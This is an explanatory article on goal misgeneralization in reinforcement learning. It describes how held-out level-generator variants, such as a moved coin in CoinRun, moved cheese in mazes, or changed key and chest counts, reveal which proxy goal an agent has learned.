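# Held-out generator variants: testing which goal an agent has learned by changing what training kept fixed

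## Level generators, proxy goals and test levels that tell goals apart

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Much of this research uses simple video games. Researchers usually write a program, called a level generator, to produce as many levels as the training needs, rather than drawing them by hand.

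Every generator varies some features of its levels and keeps others the same, and the constant features can hide which goal an agent has learned. Suppose the agent earns its reward by touching a coin, and the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then scores the same whether it looks for the coin or just runs right. A held-out generator variant changes a feature that stayed constant during training, here the coin's position. The tester then watches whether the agent goes to the coin or to the place where coins used to be.

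### Generators, parameters and seeds

A level is the complete starting situation for an episode, or single attempt at the game. It consists of the layout of walls or platforms, the agent's starting position and the position of every object. A generator parameter is a setting that controls what levels look like, such as how many keys they contain or which cells the goal object may appear in. A seed is a whole number that determines the generator's random choices. With the same parameters, a seed always produces the same level, and a new seed produces a different level of the same general kind. A level distribution is the set of probabilities with which a generator produces each possible level when seeds are chosen at random.

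*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple level generator in which a mouse searches for cheese on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. The generator puts the cheese in the top-left corner, turns each remaining cell into a wall with a probability of 25%, and places the mouse on a free cell. The wall probability and the rule for placing the cheese are parameters, while the seed determines which cells become walls and where the mouse starts. A second version of the generator changes only the rule for the cheese, which can be placed on any free cell. For an agent trained only on the first version, levels from the second form a held-out variant, meaning a test distribution made by changing a parameter that was constant, or nearly so, in training. It is also a one-factor variant, because only one parameter differs.

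*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two designs for environments. In some, the researcher supplies only a seed, and the code makes every other choice internally. In controllable environments, the researcher directly sets factors such as friction, color scheme or number of objects. Of the 55 environments in the survey's catalog, 21 use seed-driven generation, some alongside controllable factors. The design determines which tests a researcher can run without rewriting the game.

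### Training on generated levels

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In practice, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture of the game and outputs a probability for each available action. Before training, these probabilities are close to arbitrary. The training algorithm runs the policy on a batch of generated levels, records the observations, actions and rewards, and changes the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. It then repeats the process with the updated network on a new batch. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each cycle ran 256 games in parallel for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps in total. Training lasted 200 million steps, roughly 6,100 cycles.

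Training increases the expected return. Return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward counts in full on the first step, is multiplied by γ on the second, by γ² on the third, and so on. A short route to the cheese is therefore worth more than a long one.

The designer's purpose, such as getting the agent to reach the coin or the cheese, enters this loop only through the reward. If two rules of behavior earn the same return on every training level, the reward does not favor either one. Which one the network learns then depends on what its architecture and the training algorithm make easy to learn.

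### The standard Procgen test

Procgen is a suite of 16 arcade-style games from OpenAI with generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen, as described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and their protocol has become standard. The agent trains on a set of 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode. It then plays levels drawn from the generator's full output, with no further learning, and the researcher reports its average return.

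The protocol is good at catching memorization. When the Procgen researchers varied the size of the training set, agents with few training levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the difference. Kirk and colleagues define this difference as the generalization gap of a policy π:

GenGap(π) = average return of π on the training levels − average return of π on the test levels

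A policy that had only memorized 500 solutions would have a large gap, but one that follows a proxy may have none. The game CoinRun shows why.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, which later became part of Procgen. The agent starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and obstacles and enemies lie between them. Touching the coin gives the only reward and ends the level. Procgen's generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the location of the crates, and the location and type of the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right.

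Two agents can be equally skilled at jumping and dodging but have different goals. One heads for the coin wherever it is, while the other heads for the right-hand end and ignores coins. When the coin is at the right-hand end, both can take the same route and both finish by touching it, so their expected returns are equal. The coin is there in every training and test level, because the same generator makes both sets with the same rule for placing the coin, and only the seeds differ. The two agents therefore have equal training scores, test scores and generalization gaps. If a coin is worth 10 points and each agent dies on one level in ten, each averages 9 points on both training and test levels.

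Adding levels from the same generator does not show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or to move right. In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained one agent on levels drawn from 2³² possible seeds. It met about two million distinct levels, and they averaged its final performance over 10,000 episodes. The coin was at the far right in every level. Agents with either goal would therefore get the same score, and a larger test sample would only measure that score more precisely.

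The Procgen designers wrote that mastering one of their games takes a policy that holds up along every axis of variation. That is fair, but it covers only the axes that the generator varies, and each game keeps different ones fixed. In Ninja, another Procgen platform game, the rewarded mushroom is at the end of the level. In Climber, the final platform always contains a star. CoinRun-Platforms, a harder CoinRun variant from the 2018 paper, scatters several coins across the level at random, so running right would be a poor substitute for looking for coins. Finding out which proxies a game permits therefore requires looking at its generator.

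Kirk and colleagues point out that with a seed-only generator, a researcher can choose little besides the number of training levels, and the only meaningful test set is the generator's full output. If the generator has controllable parameters, the researcher can also pick test values for each one inside or outside its training range. Kirk and colleagues also describe training sets in which two factors always vary together, so an agent cannot learn from them that the factors can vary independently. CoinRun is an extreme case because its generator always places the coin at the end of the level, and separating the two requires changing the generator. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

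### Two goals and two kinds of failure

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, as expressed by the training reward. In CoinRun, it is to reach the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behavior on the training levels, such as reaching the right-hand end. A proxy goal doesn't have to be a place. In a maze where opening a chest uses up one key and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, collecting keys works as a proxy as long as keys are scarce.

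Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently outside the training distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, the agent can no longer act competently, whatever its goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small maze in which the start and the goal stay in the same two cells throughout training. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it walks straight to the goal's old cell after the goal is moved. When the start is moved instead, a policy that had memorized a sequence of moves gets stuck, which is a capability failure. A robust policy reaches the goal from any start, wherever the goal is. The two failures can produce identical scores, so a low score alone does not show which one occurred.

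"Goal" in these definitions describes behavior. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent *appears* to optimize another reward, and they do not assume that its network represents that reward. They formalize this by comparing how well two mixtures explain the agent's recorded path. One consists of agents that each pursue some reward, and the other consists of policies with no goal built in. The policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if the reward is low and the path is on average more probable under the goal-seeking mixture. They concede that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and most experiments rely on simpler evidence.

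Goal misgeneralization is also different from a badly written reward, which can let an agent score highly while doing something unwanted. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly even though the reward is correct.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the test. The agent may still learn the intended goal when both conditions hold. A held-out variant deliberately breaks the correlation to test whether the agent learned the proxy or the intended goal.

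### Distinguishing levels, in symbols and in words

A changed parameter is useful only if the resulting levels actually separate the two goals, and whether a level does so is a matter of definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues make exact. Write θ for a level, π for a policy, R for the intended goal and P for the proxy goal. Both goals are reward functions, that is, rules that assign a number to each step of play. Vᴿ(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ when R supplies the rewards, and Vᴾ(π; θ) is the same quantity when P supplies them. The regret of a policy is its shortfall against the best possible policy on that level:

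Gᴿ(π; θ) = max_π′ Vᴿ(π′; θ) − Vᴿ(π; θ)

The main version of the theory assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. A mouse that could not see the cheese might lose return for reasons unrelated to its goal.

A level θ is **non-distinguishing** if

arg max_π Vᴾ(π; θ) ⊆ arg max_π Vᴿ(π; θ)

The left side is the set of policies that do best under the proxy goal, and the right side is the set that do best under the intended goal. The formula means that every policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on this level also earns the highest possible return under the intended goal. Such a level can never count against perfect proxy pursuit, in training or in a test.

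The condition requires only that policies optimal under the proxy goal are also optimal under the intended goal; the reverse need not hold. For example, if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero under the intended goal, and zero is the best available. Perfect corner-seeking is then optimal under the intended goal, as is every other policy, so the level is non-distinguishing.

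For a constant C ≥ 0, a level θ is **possibly C-distinguishing** if

arg max_π Vᴾ(π; θ) ⊈ {π : Vᴿ(π; θ) ≥ max_π′ Vᴿ(π′; θ) − C}

The set on the right contains the policies whose return is within C of the best. The condition holds when at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C under the intended goal. With C = 0, every level is either non-distinguishing or possibly distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some return under the intended goal, but never more than C.

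These levels are called "possibly distinguishing" because a level qualifies if even one policy that is optimal under the proxy goal does badly under the intended goal. Other policies that are also optimal under the proxy goal may do much better. Take a maze in which the mouse can reach the cheese but walls seal off the corner. No policy can earn anything under the proxy goal, so all policies are tied for best, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore meets the definition, but an agent that had learned to seek the corner might do anything in such a maze, and might well reach the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly shorten the term to "distinguishing levels", but the qualification still applies.

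Their third definition moves from single levels to distributions. A **proxy-distinguishing distribution shift** is a tuple ⟨α, β, C, Λ_train, Λ_deploy⟩ with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1 and C ≥ 0, where Λ_train and Λ_deploy are level distributions such that

Λ_train(C-distinguishing levels) = α and Λ_train(non-distinguishing levels) = 1 − α

Λ_deploy(C-distinguishing levels) = β and Λ_deploy(non-distinguishing levels) = 1 − β

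Levels on which pursuing the proxy can lose the agent more than C make up a share α of training and a larger share β of what the agent meets afterward. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy does no harm. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1, where during training the agent hardly ever meets a level that penalizes the proxy, and afterward it meets little else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the definition to prove theorems about training objectives, but it is just as useful for describing tests.

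Under the standard Procgen protocol, CoinRun has α = 0 and β = 0 for the run-right proxy. A proxy-distinguishing shift by definition requires β to exceed α, so there is none here, however many fresh seeds the tester uses. A held-out variant for an agent with α = 0 needs a β above zero, preferably near 1.

### A mouse in a corridor

A plausible variant can fall far short of that, as a small example shows. A mouse stands in a corridor one cell wide, with a corner four steps to its right and a dead end three steps to its left. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode continues after the mouse has eaten. If the cheese is d steps away, the best possible return is 0.9^(d−1), because a reward on the first step is not discounted.

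In training, the cheese was always in the corner. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner. The mouse has learned to pursue this goal, so it walks four steps to the right and stays there. The tester now moves the cheese.

| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | Return of the corner-seeker | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 4 steps right | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
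| On the way, 3 steps right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| On the way, 1 step right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| In the dead end, 3 steps left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner or anywhere on the way to it, because it walks over the cheese as early as possible without looking for it. These levels are non-distinguishing, even though the cheese has moved in two of the three rows. The mouse loses something only when the cheese is in the dead end, where it loses the entire 0.81. That level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.81.

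The dead end also shows what "possibly" means. Another mouse might run to the corner first, then walk the seven cells to the dead end. It reaches the corner just as fast, so it is also optimal for the proxy goal. But it reaches the cheese on step 11, so its return is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and its regret is 0.46 instead of 0.81. A tester who checked only whether the mouse ever ate the cheese would count this as a success.

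It matters that the episode continues after the mouse eats the cheese. Suppose instead that eating ended the episode, with the cheese two steps to the right. The mouse could then never get past the cheese to the corner, so every policy would earn zero under the proxy goal and all of them would tie for best, including standing still. Because a mouse that stands still never reaches the cheese, the level would formally count as distinguishing. Yet the mouse that walks right would still eat the cheese on its second step and collect the full return. The formal label depends on what some proxy-optimal policy could do, so a tester still has to ask what the suspected policy would do.

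Suppose next that the tester's generator relocates the cheese at random, putting it in the dead end in 40% of the relocated levels and three steps to the right in the other 60%. The best possible return is 0.81 on every level. The corner-seeker falls short of this by an average of 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.32, so its average return is about 0.49. It ignores the cheese but still gets 60% of the maximum. This 60% is the accidental success rate, which is how often an agent that ignores the goal object would reach it by chance. Someone who saw only the average return might conclude that the mouse had half learned the intended goal.

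Full-sized generators have the same problem, usually in a milder form. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the cheese land on any free cell of their maze, and they describe the resulting levels as only mostly distinguishing. The cheese still lands in the corner in about one level in 169. In about 7% of levels, walls separate the mouse from the cheese, so no behavior can earn any reward. That share is about 18% when the cheese is in the corner, because a corner is easier to wall off, so moving the cheese also changes how many levels are solvable. In their keys-and-chests maze, levels with 10 keys and 3 chests usually penalize an agent that collects keys for their own sake, but not if all the keys happen to lie on a shortest path through the chests.

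Moving an object at random therefore does not make every level informative. For each level, a tester has to check that a mouse following the suspected proxy would miss the cheese, and that it could reach the cheese by another route.

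## Experiments that changed one generator parameter

Langosco and colleagues ran five tests in 2022, including the moved coin in CoinRun, and much of the later work repeats or extends them. The tests changed the position of the goal object, its appearance, the number of useful objects or the behavior of a wall. Evan Hubinger had already proposed moving the goal in a maze, and Matthew Barnett had already proposed a maze with keys and chests, both in posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion.

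All five tests used similar agents, which chose each action from the current image alone. Training generally lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The standard Procgen protocol uses 200 times fewer levels, so these agents were unlikely to succeed by memorizing solutions. They did not see the test levels during training and did not learn during the tests. Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior was consistent across several training runs with different random seeds.

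| What changed | Training | Test | What the agent did | Proxy this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the coin (CoinRun) | Right-hand end | Random reachable place | Ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin | Move right |
| Position of the cheese (Maze I) | Top right corner | Random place | Went to the top right corner | Reach that corner |
| Behavior of the end wall (CoinRun) | Solid | Permeable | Passed through it in all 114 cases | Move right, rather than reach the wall |
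| Numbers of keys and chests (Keys and Chests) | Two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest | Collect keys |
| Appearance of the goal (Maze II) | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time | Reach the yellow object |

### Moving the coin and the cheese

For the CoinRun test, the generator moved the coin, worth 10 points, from beside the right-hand wall to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin but still got past the obstacles and enemies competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing in their own modified version of the game. When the coin was in the middle of the level, their agent ran to the end and typically ignored the coin.

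An agent that misses the coin in CoinRun has plenty of time to go back for it, since levels last up to 1,000 steps in the original design by Cobbe and colleagues. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) shows an agent that instead kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A second agent in the same situation turned back and took the coin, so the first agent was not trapped. The second agent had continued to learn on the moved-coin levels, with a person choosing between two candidate goals in place of any reward. The first agent did touch the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 56%, which suggests that the first agent touched it by accident.

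The maze test, Maze I, reversed the roles of the standard and modified generators. Procgen's standard maze generator already puts the cheese in a random place, so Langosco and colleagues modified the training generator to keep it in the top right corner and used the standard one as the test. Their agent ignored the cheese in the test and went to the corner. A held-out variant can therefore be the standard generator, provided the agent hasn't trained on its levels.

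Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the open cells without creating loops, so there is exactly one route between any two cells, apart from backtracking. The cheese is always reachable, unlike in the mazes with randomly placed walls described earlier. A mouse heading for the corner meets the cheese only if the cheese is on its route, so it is fairly easy to tell the two goals apart by watching where the mouse turns.

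The maze result is also better evidence of a learned destination than the CoinRun result. In CoinRun, an agent can reach the end by moving right and jumping over obstacles. That habit fails in a maze, where the route to the top right corner often goes left or down first. A mouse that reliably reaches the corner of an unfamiliar maze must respond to the layout of the walls.

### A wall the agent can pass through

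An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might have learned any of several proxies, such as moving right or heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin in training. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish these two, because the wall is still at the right-hand end and still stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. They reasoned that an agent seeking the wall should stay there, or return to it after passing through, while an agent that moves right should keep going. Their agent went through and continued right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

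The coin cannot have been in its usual place in these episodes, because touching it would have ended them before the agent passed the wall. The test therefore differs from training in both the coin's position and the wall, so the natural comparison is with the earlier moved-coin test, where the wall was solid.

The result rules out a policy that stays at the wall, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent learned to seek. Every successful training episode ended beside the wall, when the agent touched the coin, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop there. A policy that had learned to reach the wall by pressing right might also run through a permeable one. "Move right" is still the simplest description of what the agent did.

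The same experiments revealed an inconsistency between the two outputs of the agent's network, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The critic estimates how much return the agent can expect from its current situation, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Both outputs use the same image-processing layers, but the critic has no effect on the agent's actions after training.

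Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic responded to by comparing its average estimate on 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although they concede that the coin may have had some influence. The direction of a pixel's influence was hard to interpret, since even buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate.

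In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor kept moving right, away from the position the critic rated highest. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two learned different proxies, and that the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to favor the wall.

The critic's high estimate at the wall was accurate in training, because an agent that reached the wall was about to receive 10 points. The estimate became wrong only when the coin moved. A tester therefore cannot infer the policy's goal from the critic. Langosco and colleagues add that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the correct values, because the actor might still generalize differently.

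### Success and failure across cheese positions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped an agent's success over a whole maze to check whether an agent that "ignores the cheese" fails in the same way everywhere. In their version, the training corner is the top left instead of the top right. They made 122 levels with the same walls and the same starting position for the mouse, changing only where the cheese was. The levels cover every cell in the 169-cell grid except the starting cell and the 46 that hold walls.

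They ran each trained policy for 512 steps on each of the 122 levels and calculated its average return per episode. They then colored each cell of the maze according to the policy's return when the cheese was there. Distance has little effect on these colors because, with a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 30 steps away is still worth about 0.97 to a mouse that takes the shortest route. A return far below that means the mouse often failed to reach the cheese or took a very long time.

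The maps show that some policies generalize only partially, collecting the cheese in one part of the maze and missing it in another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found isolated "blind spots", positions where a policy failed even though its training method had produced fairly robust behavior overall. The area where policies succeeded tended to grow when training included more levels with relocated cheese.

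An average over the 122 levels would hide this pattern. Ignoring the small effect of distance, a policy that reaches the cheese on half of its attempts wherever the cheese is would have an average return of about 0.5. So would a policy that always reaches the cheese in 61 positions and never in the other 61. A tester who knew only the second policy's average could not predict in which positions it would fail.

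The walls and the start are the same in every level, so a difference in score between two cells cannot come from an easier layout elsewhere in the maze. The exception is a cell that walls seal off, where every policy scores zero. The map shows the walls, so a reader can identify such cells. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped only one layout and the first of eight training runs for each method, so another run or maze could have blind spots in different places.

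Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a pattern in where such failures occur. They studied a network from Langosco and colleagues whose training levels had the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells, rather than always in the corner itself. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a square they call the decision square. The network went to the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others, it went to the corner or reached neither.

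To test whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps through the maze from the decision square to the cheese. The model predicted the choice correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square helped to predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps. The policy seems to respond to cheese that looks close in the picture, even if the walls make the route long. They found mostly consistent results in more than a dozen other networks trained with different regions for the cheese.

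They also showed that this policy sometimes fails to pursue the cheese even though its network detects it. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels, or grids of internal values, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity of those channels with values recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes; if the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. Manually raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze.

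### More keys than chests

The Keys and Chests experiment changed how many keys and chests a level contains. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed that ratio. The rules and the reward stayed the same.

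In a level with four keys and eight chests, the agent can open at most four chests, and it needs every key to do so. In a level with eight keys and four chests, it can still open only four, so half the keys are useless. An agent that cared only about chests would ignore any out-of-the-way key once it had enough. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained instead went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

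The agent also occasionally moved toward the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. An agent that gathered spare keys only as a precaution before opening chests would have no reason to do this. The behavior suggests that the policy responds to the sight of a key, whether or not the key is useful.

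Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys are more frequent milestones than opened chests. Unlike the corner of a maze, keys are useful for the intended goal in both training and the test. The agent goes wrong only by collecting too many keys or collecting them too early.

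Because of this overlap, return is an imprecise measure of which goal an agent has learned. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 50 steps reduces the value of each later chest by only about 5%. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest can score nearly as well as one that takes no unnecessary keys. The difference is larger if the detour uses up the episode or the agent gets stuck at the key display.

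Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured key collecting directly. They rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels, and recorded the average number of keys the agent carried. At most three keys could be useful in a test level, so an agent carrying more than three was probably overvaluing keys. Across their training conditions, the trend in keys carried matched the trend in lost return, which supports the key-collecting explanation over a general loss of skill.

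### A yellow gem or a red line

Maze II removed position as a clue by placing objects at random in both training and testing. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test levels contained a red line, which matched the training goal in shape, and a yellow gem, which matched it in color. Langosco and colleagues report that their agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise usually pursued the gem. It did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

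In the coin and cheese tests, the training reward still determines the right behavior, because the coin and the cheese are still there. It does not in Maze II, because the agent was rewarded for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, and neither test object is both. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the outcome goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. A tester who changes an object's appearance has to decide in advance which feature defines the goal, since otherwise any choice the agent makes could count as a failure.

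Maze II is also not strictly a one-factor variant, because its test levels differ from the training levels in the line's color and in having a second object.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem when they examined what the agent could see. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze 25 cells wide, each cell is then only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When either object survived, it was one to four colored pixels.

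The 89% figure is weak evidence about which feature the agent had learned to follow. If the agent could see only one object, walking to it did not show a preference for color over shape. Even when both objects were visible, so few pixels contained very little information about shape.

### Color channels, random seeds and outliers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game to settle the question. Every maze was 5 by 5 cells, which made the objects large enough to see, and the objects had pure colors. The mazes had no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes of GPU time, which let the researchers train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes.

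The researchers began with 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels, which contained two objects. The researchers measured an agent's preference by how often it reached each object first, and its skill by how many steps its episodes lasted. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, while an agent acting at random needed 96. Even an agent with a clear target crossed the other object first about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

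Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line and kept their skill, so the original result held up in a game where the line was visible. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most were as skilled as before. Testing only red lines would therefore have led to the conclusion that these agents follow color, while testing only green lines might have led to the conclusion that many of them follow shape.

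Their explanation starts from how the agent receives a picture, which is as three grids of numbers, called channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the training reward does not favor any of these. The yellow gem is bright in the red channel and a green line is not, so an agent that relies on that channel should go to the gem. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the agents that preferred the green line were those that relied mainly on the green channel.

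This explanation is incomplete, because a yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as a green line. An agent that used only that channel's brightness would not prefer either object. Some sensitivity to shape probably makes the agents prefer the line, so they may have learned a mixture of color and shape.

The researchers suspected that the red-line and green-line tests gave different results because the background textures contain unequal amounts of the three colors. To check this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results of the two tests became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

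They also reasoned that an agent relying on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line, because a red line is dark in that channel. Across the 100 agents, the two preferences were correlated, but less strongly than they had expected (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned to prefer the line shape and, more weakly, the color green.

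Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line shows up in only one color channel. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain why, so the color-channel account is only partial.

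The dependence on the random seed is easier to establish, because the agents in each group of 100 were trained the same way. To look for rarer differences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so agents can detect it in more ways. The researchers then tested every agent on 11 different pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

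Some of the behavior was very rare. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two agents had no preference between the white line from training and a yellow line, as though they ignored the blue channel. One was highly skilled in every test and showed no color preference. A designer who trained a single agent could get any of these, and its performance on ordinary training levels might look normal.

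In more recent experiments, shape mattered more than color. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in 8-by-8 mazes that each contained a single goal object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and the other 96 on one goal and then a second. All of them then faced each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The set included one color and two shapes that were new to the agents.

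On average, the agents trained on a single goal preferred objects with the goal's shape to objects with its color, but this varied with the particular shape and color. The agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond mostly preferred red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

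Object size can explain only some of the disagreement with the earlier work. Brown and Young's agents saw maze cells up to 16 pixels across, compared with two or three in the largest mazes of the original Maze II. But the cells in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified game were about 13 pixels across, and most of their agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line. Colors and shapes probably matter too. A yellow goal is bright in two color channels, while red and blue goals are each bright in one, and a cross may be easier for a network to recognize than a thin line.

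Brown and Young found that the agents' preferences were largely predictable. They used three quarters of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the remaining quarter. With near-ties excluded, the scores predicted the preferred object correctly in about 90% of pairs, even though the agents had never seen most of those objects in training.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. A tester therefore needs to know what the generator kept fixed in every stage of an agent's training, including stages whose goal the designer has since replaced.

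Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. The seed mattered a lot in the yellow-line experiments, so the contrast between the agents trained on the red cross and the red diamond could be partly due to chance. Their finding that shape outweighed color is more secure because it comes from an average over many training goals.

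## Choosing which parameter to change

Each of these experiments began with a guess about what an agent might have learned instead of the intended goal. A tester can make such guesses more systematically by working from the generator's source code, in five steps:

1. List everything the generator decides about a level, including choices that its programmers wrote into the code as constants.
2. Mark every item that stayed constant in training or always changed together with the reward.
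3. Write down the proxy goals that each marked item allows.
4. For each possible change to a marked item, predict what an agent with the intended goal would do, and what an agent with each proxy goal would do.
5. Keep the changes for which the predictions differ most.

The list has to come from the code because a generator's settings often leave out the most important constants. *Procgen Benchmark*, the public code for the Procgen games, offers 13 options, such as the number of levels, the difficulty mode and whether to draw backgrounds. None of them moves the coin in CoinRun. The code specific to one game is often under 300 lines, so reading all of it is realistic.

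Some regularities have no obvious connection to the reward. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height predicts the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that relied on the paddle's height. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved down and missed the ball. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would class this as a shortcut policy, whereas they associate goal misgeneralization with shortcut reward functions. A tester should still mark such regularities, because an agent that loses track of the ball can look like one that has stopped trying to hit it.

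An agent's inputs limit which proxies it can learn. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and saw one image at a time, so they could not have learned to run for a certain number of steps and then stop, as an agent with memory could.

For the last two steps, it helps to put the predictions into numbers:

separation = average return of an agent with the intended goal − average return of an agent with the proxy goal

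An agent could plausibly have learned a proxy if the separation is close to zero on the training levels, because training then did little to discourage that proxy. A variant is a good test of the proxy if the separation is large on the variant's levels.

How the tester moves an object can matter as much as the decision to move it. In the 2023 CoinRun experiments described earlier, a baseline agent touched the moved coin in 56% of levels. If an agent that ignores the coin does equally well, it averages 5.6 points out of 10, which is 4.4 fewer than a perfect coin-seeker. If the tester instead put coins only on side platforms, where an agent running right touched them 10% of the time, the gap would rise to 9 points.

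A tester can estimate these figures before running the real test. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see.

### The procedure applied to CoinRun

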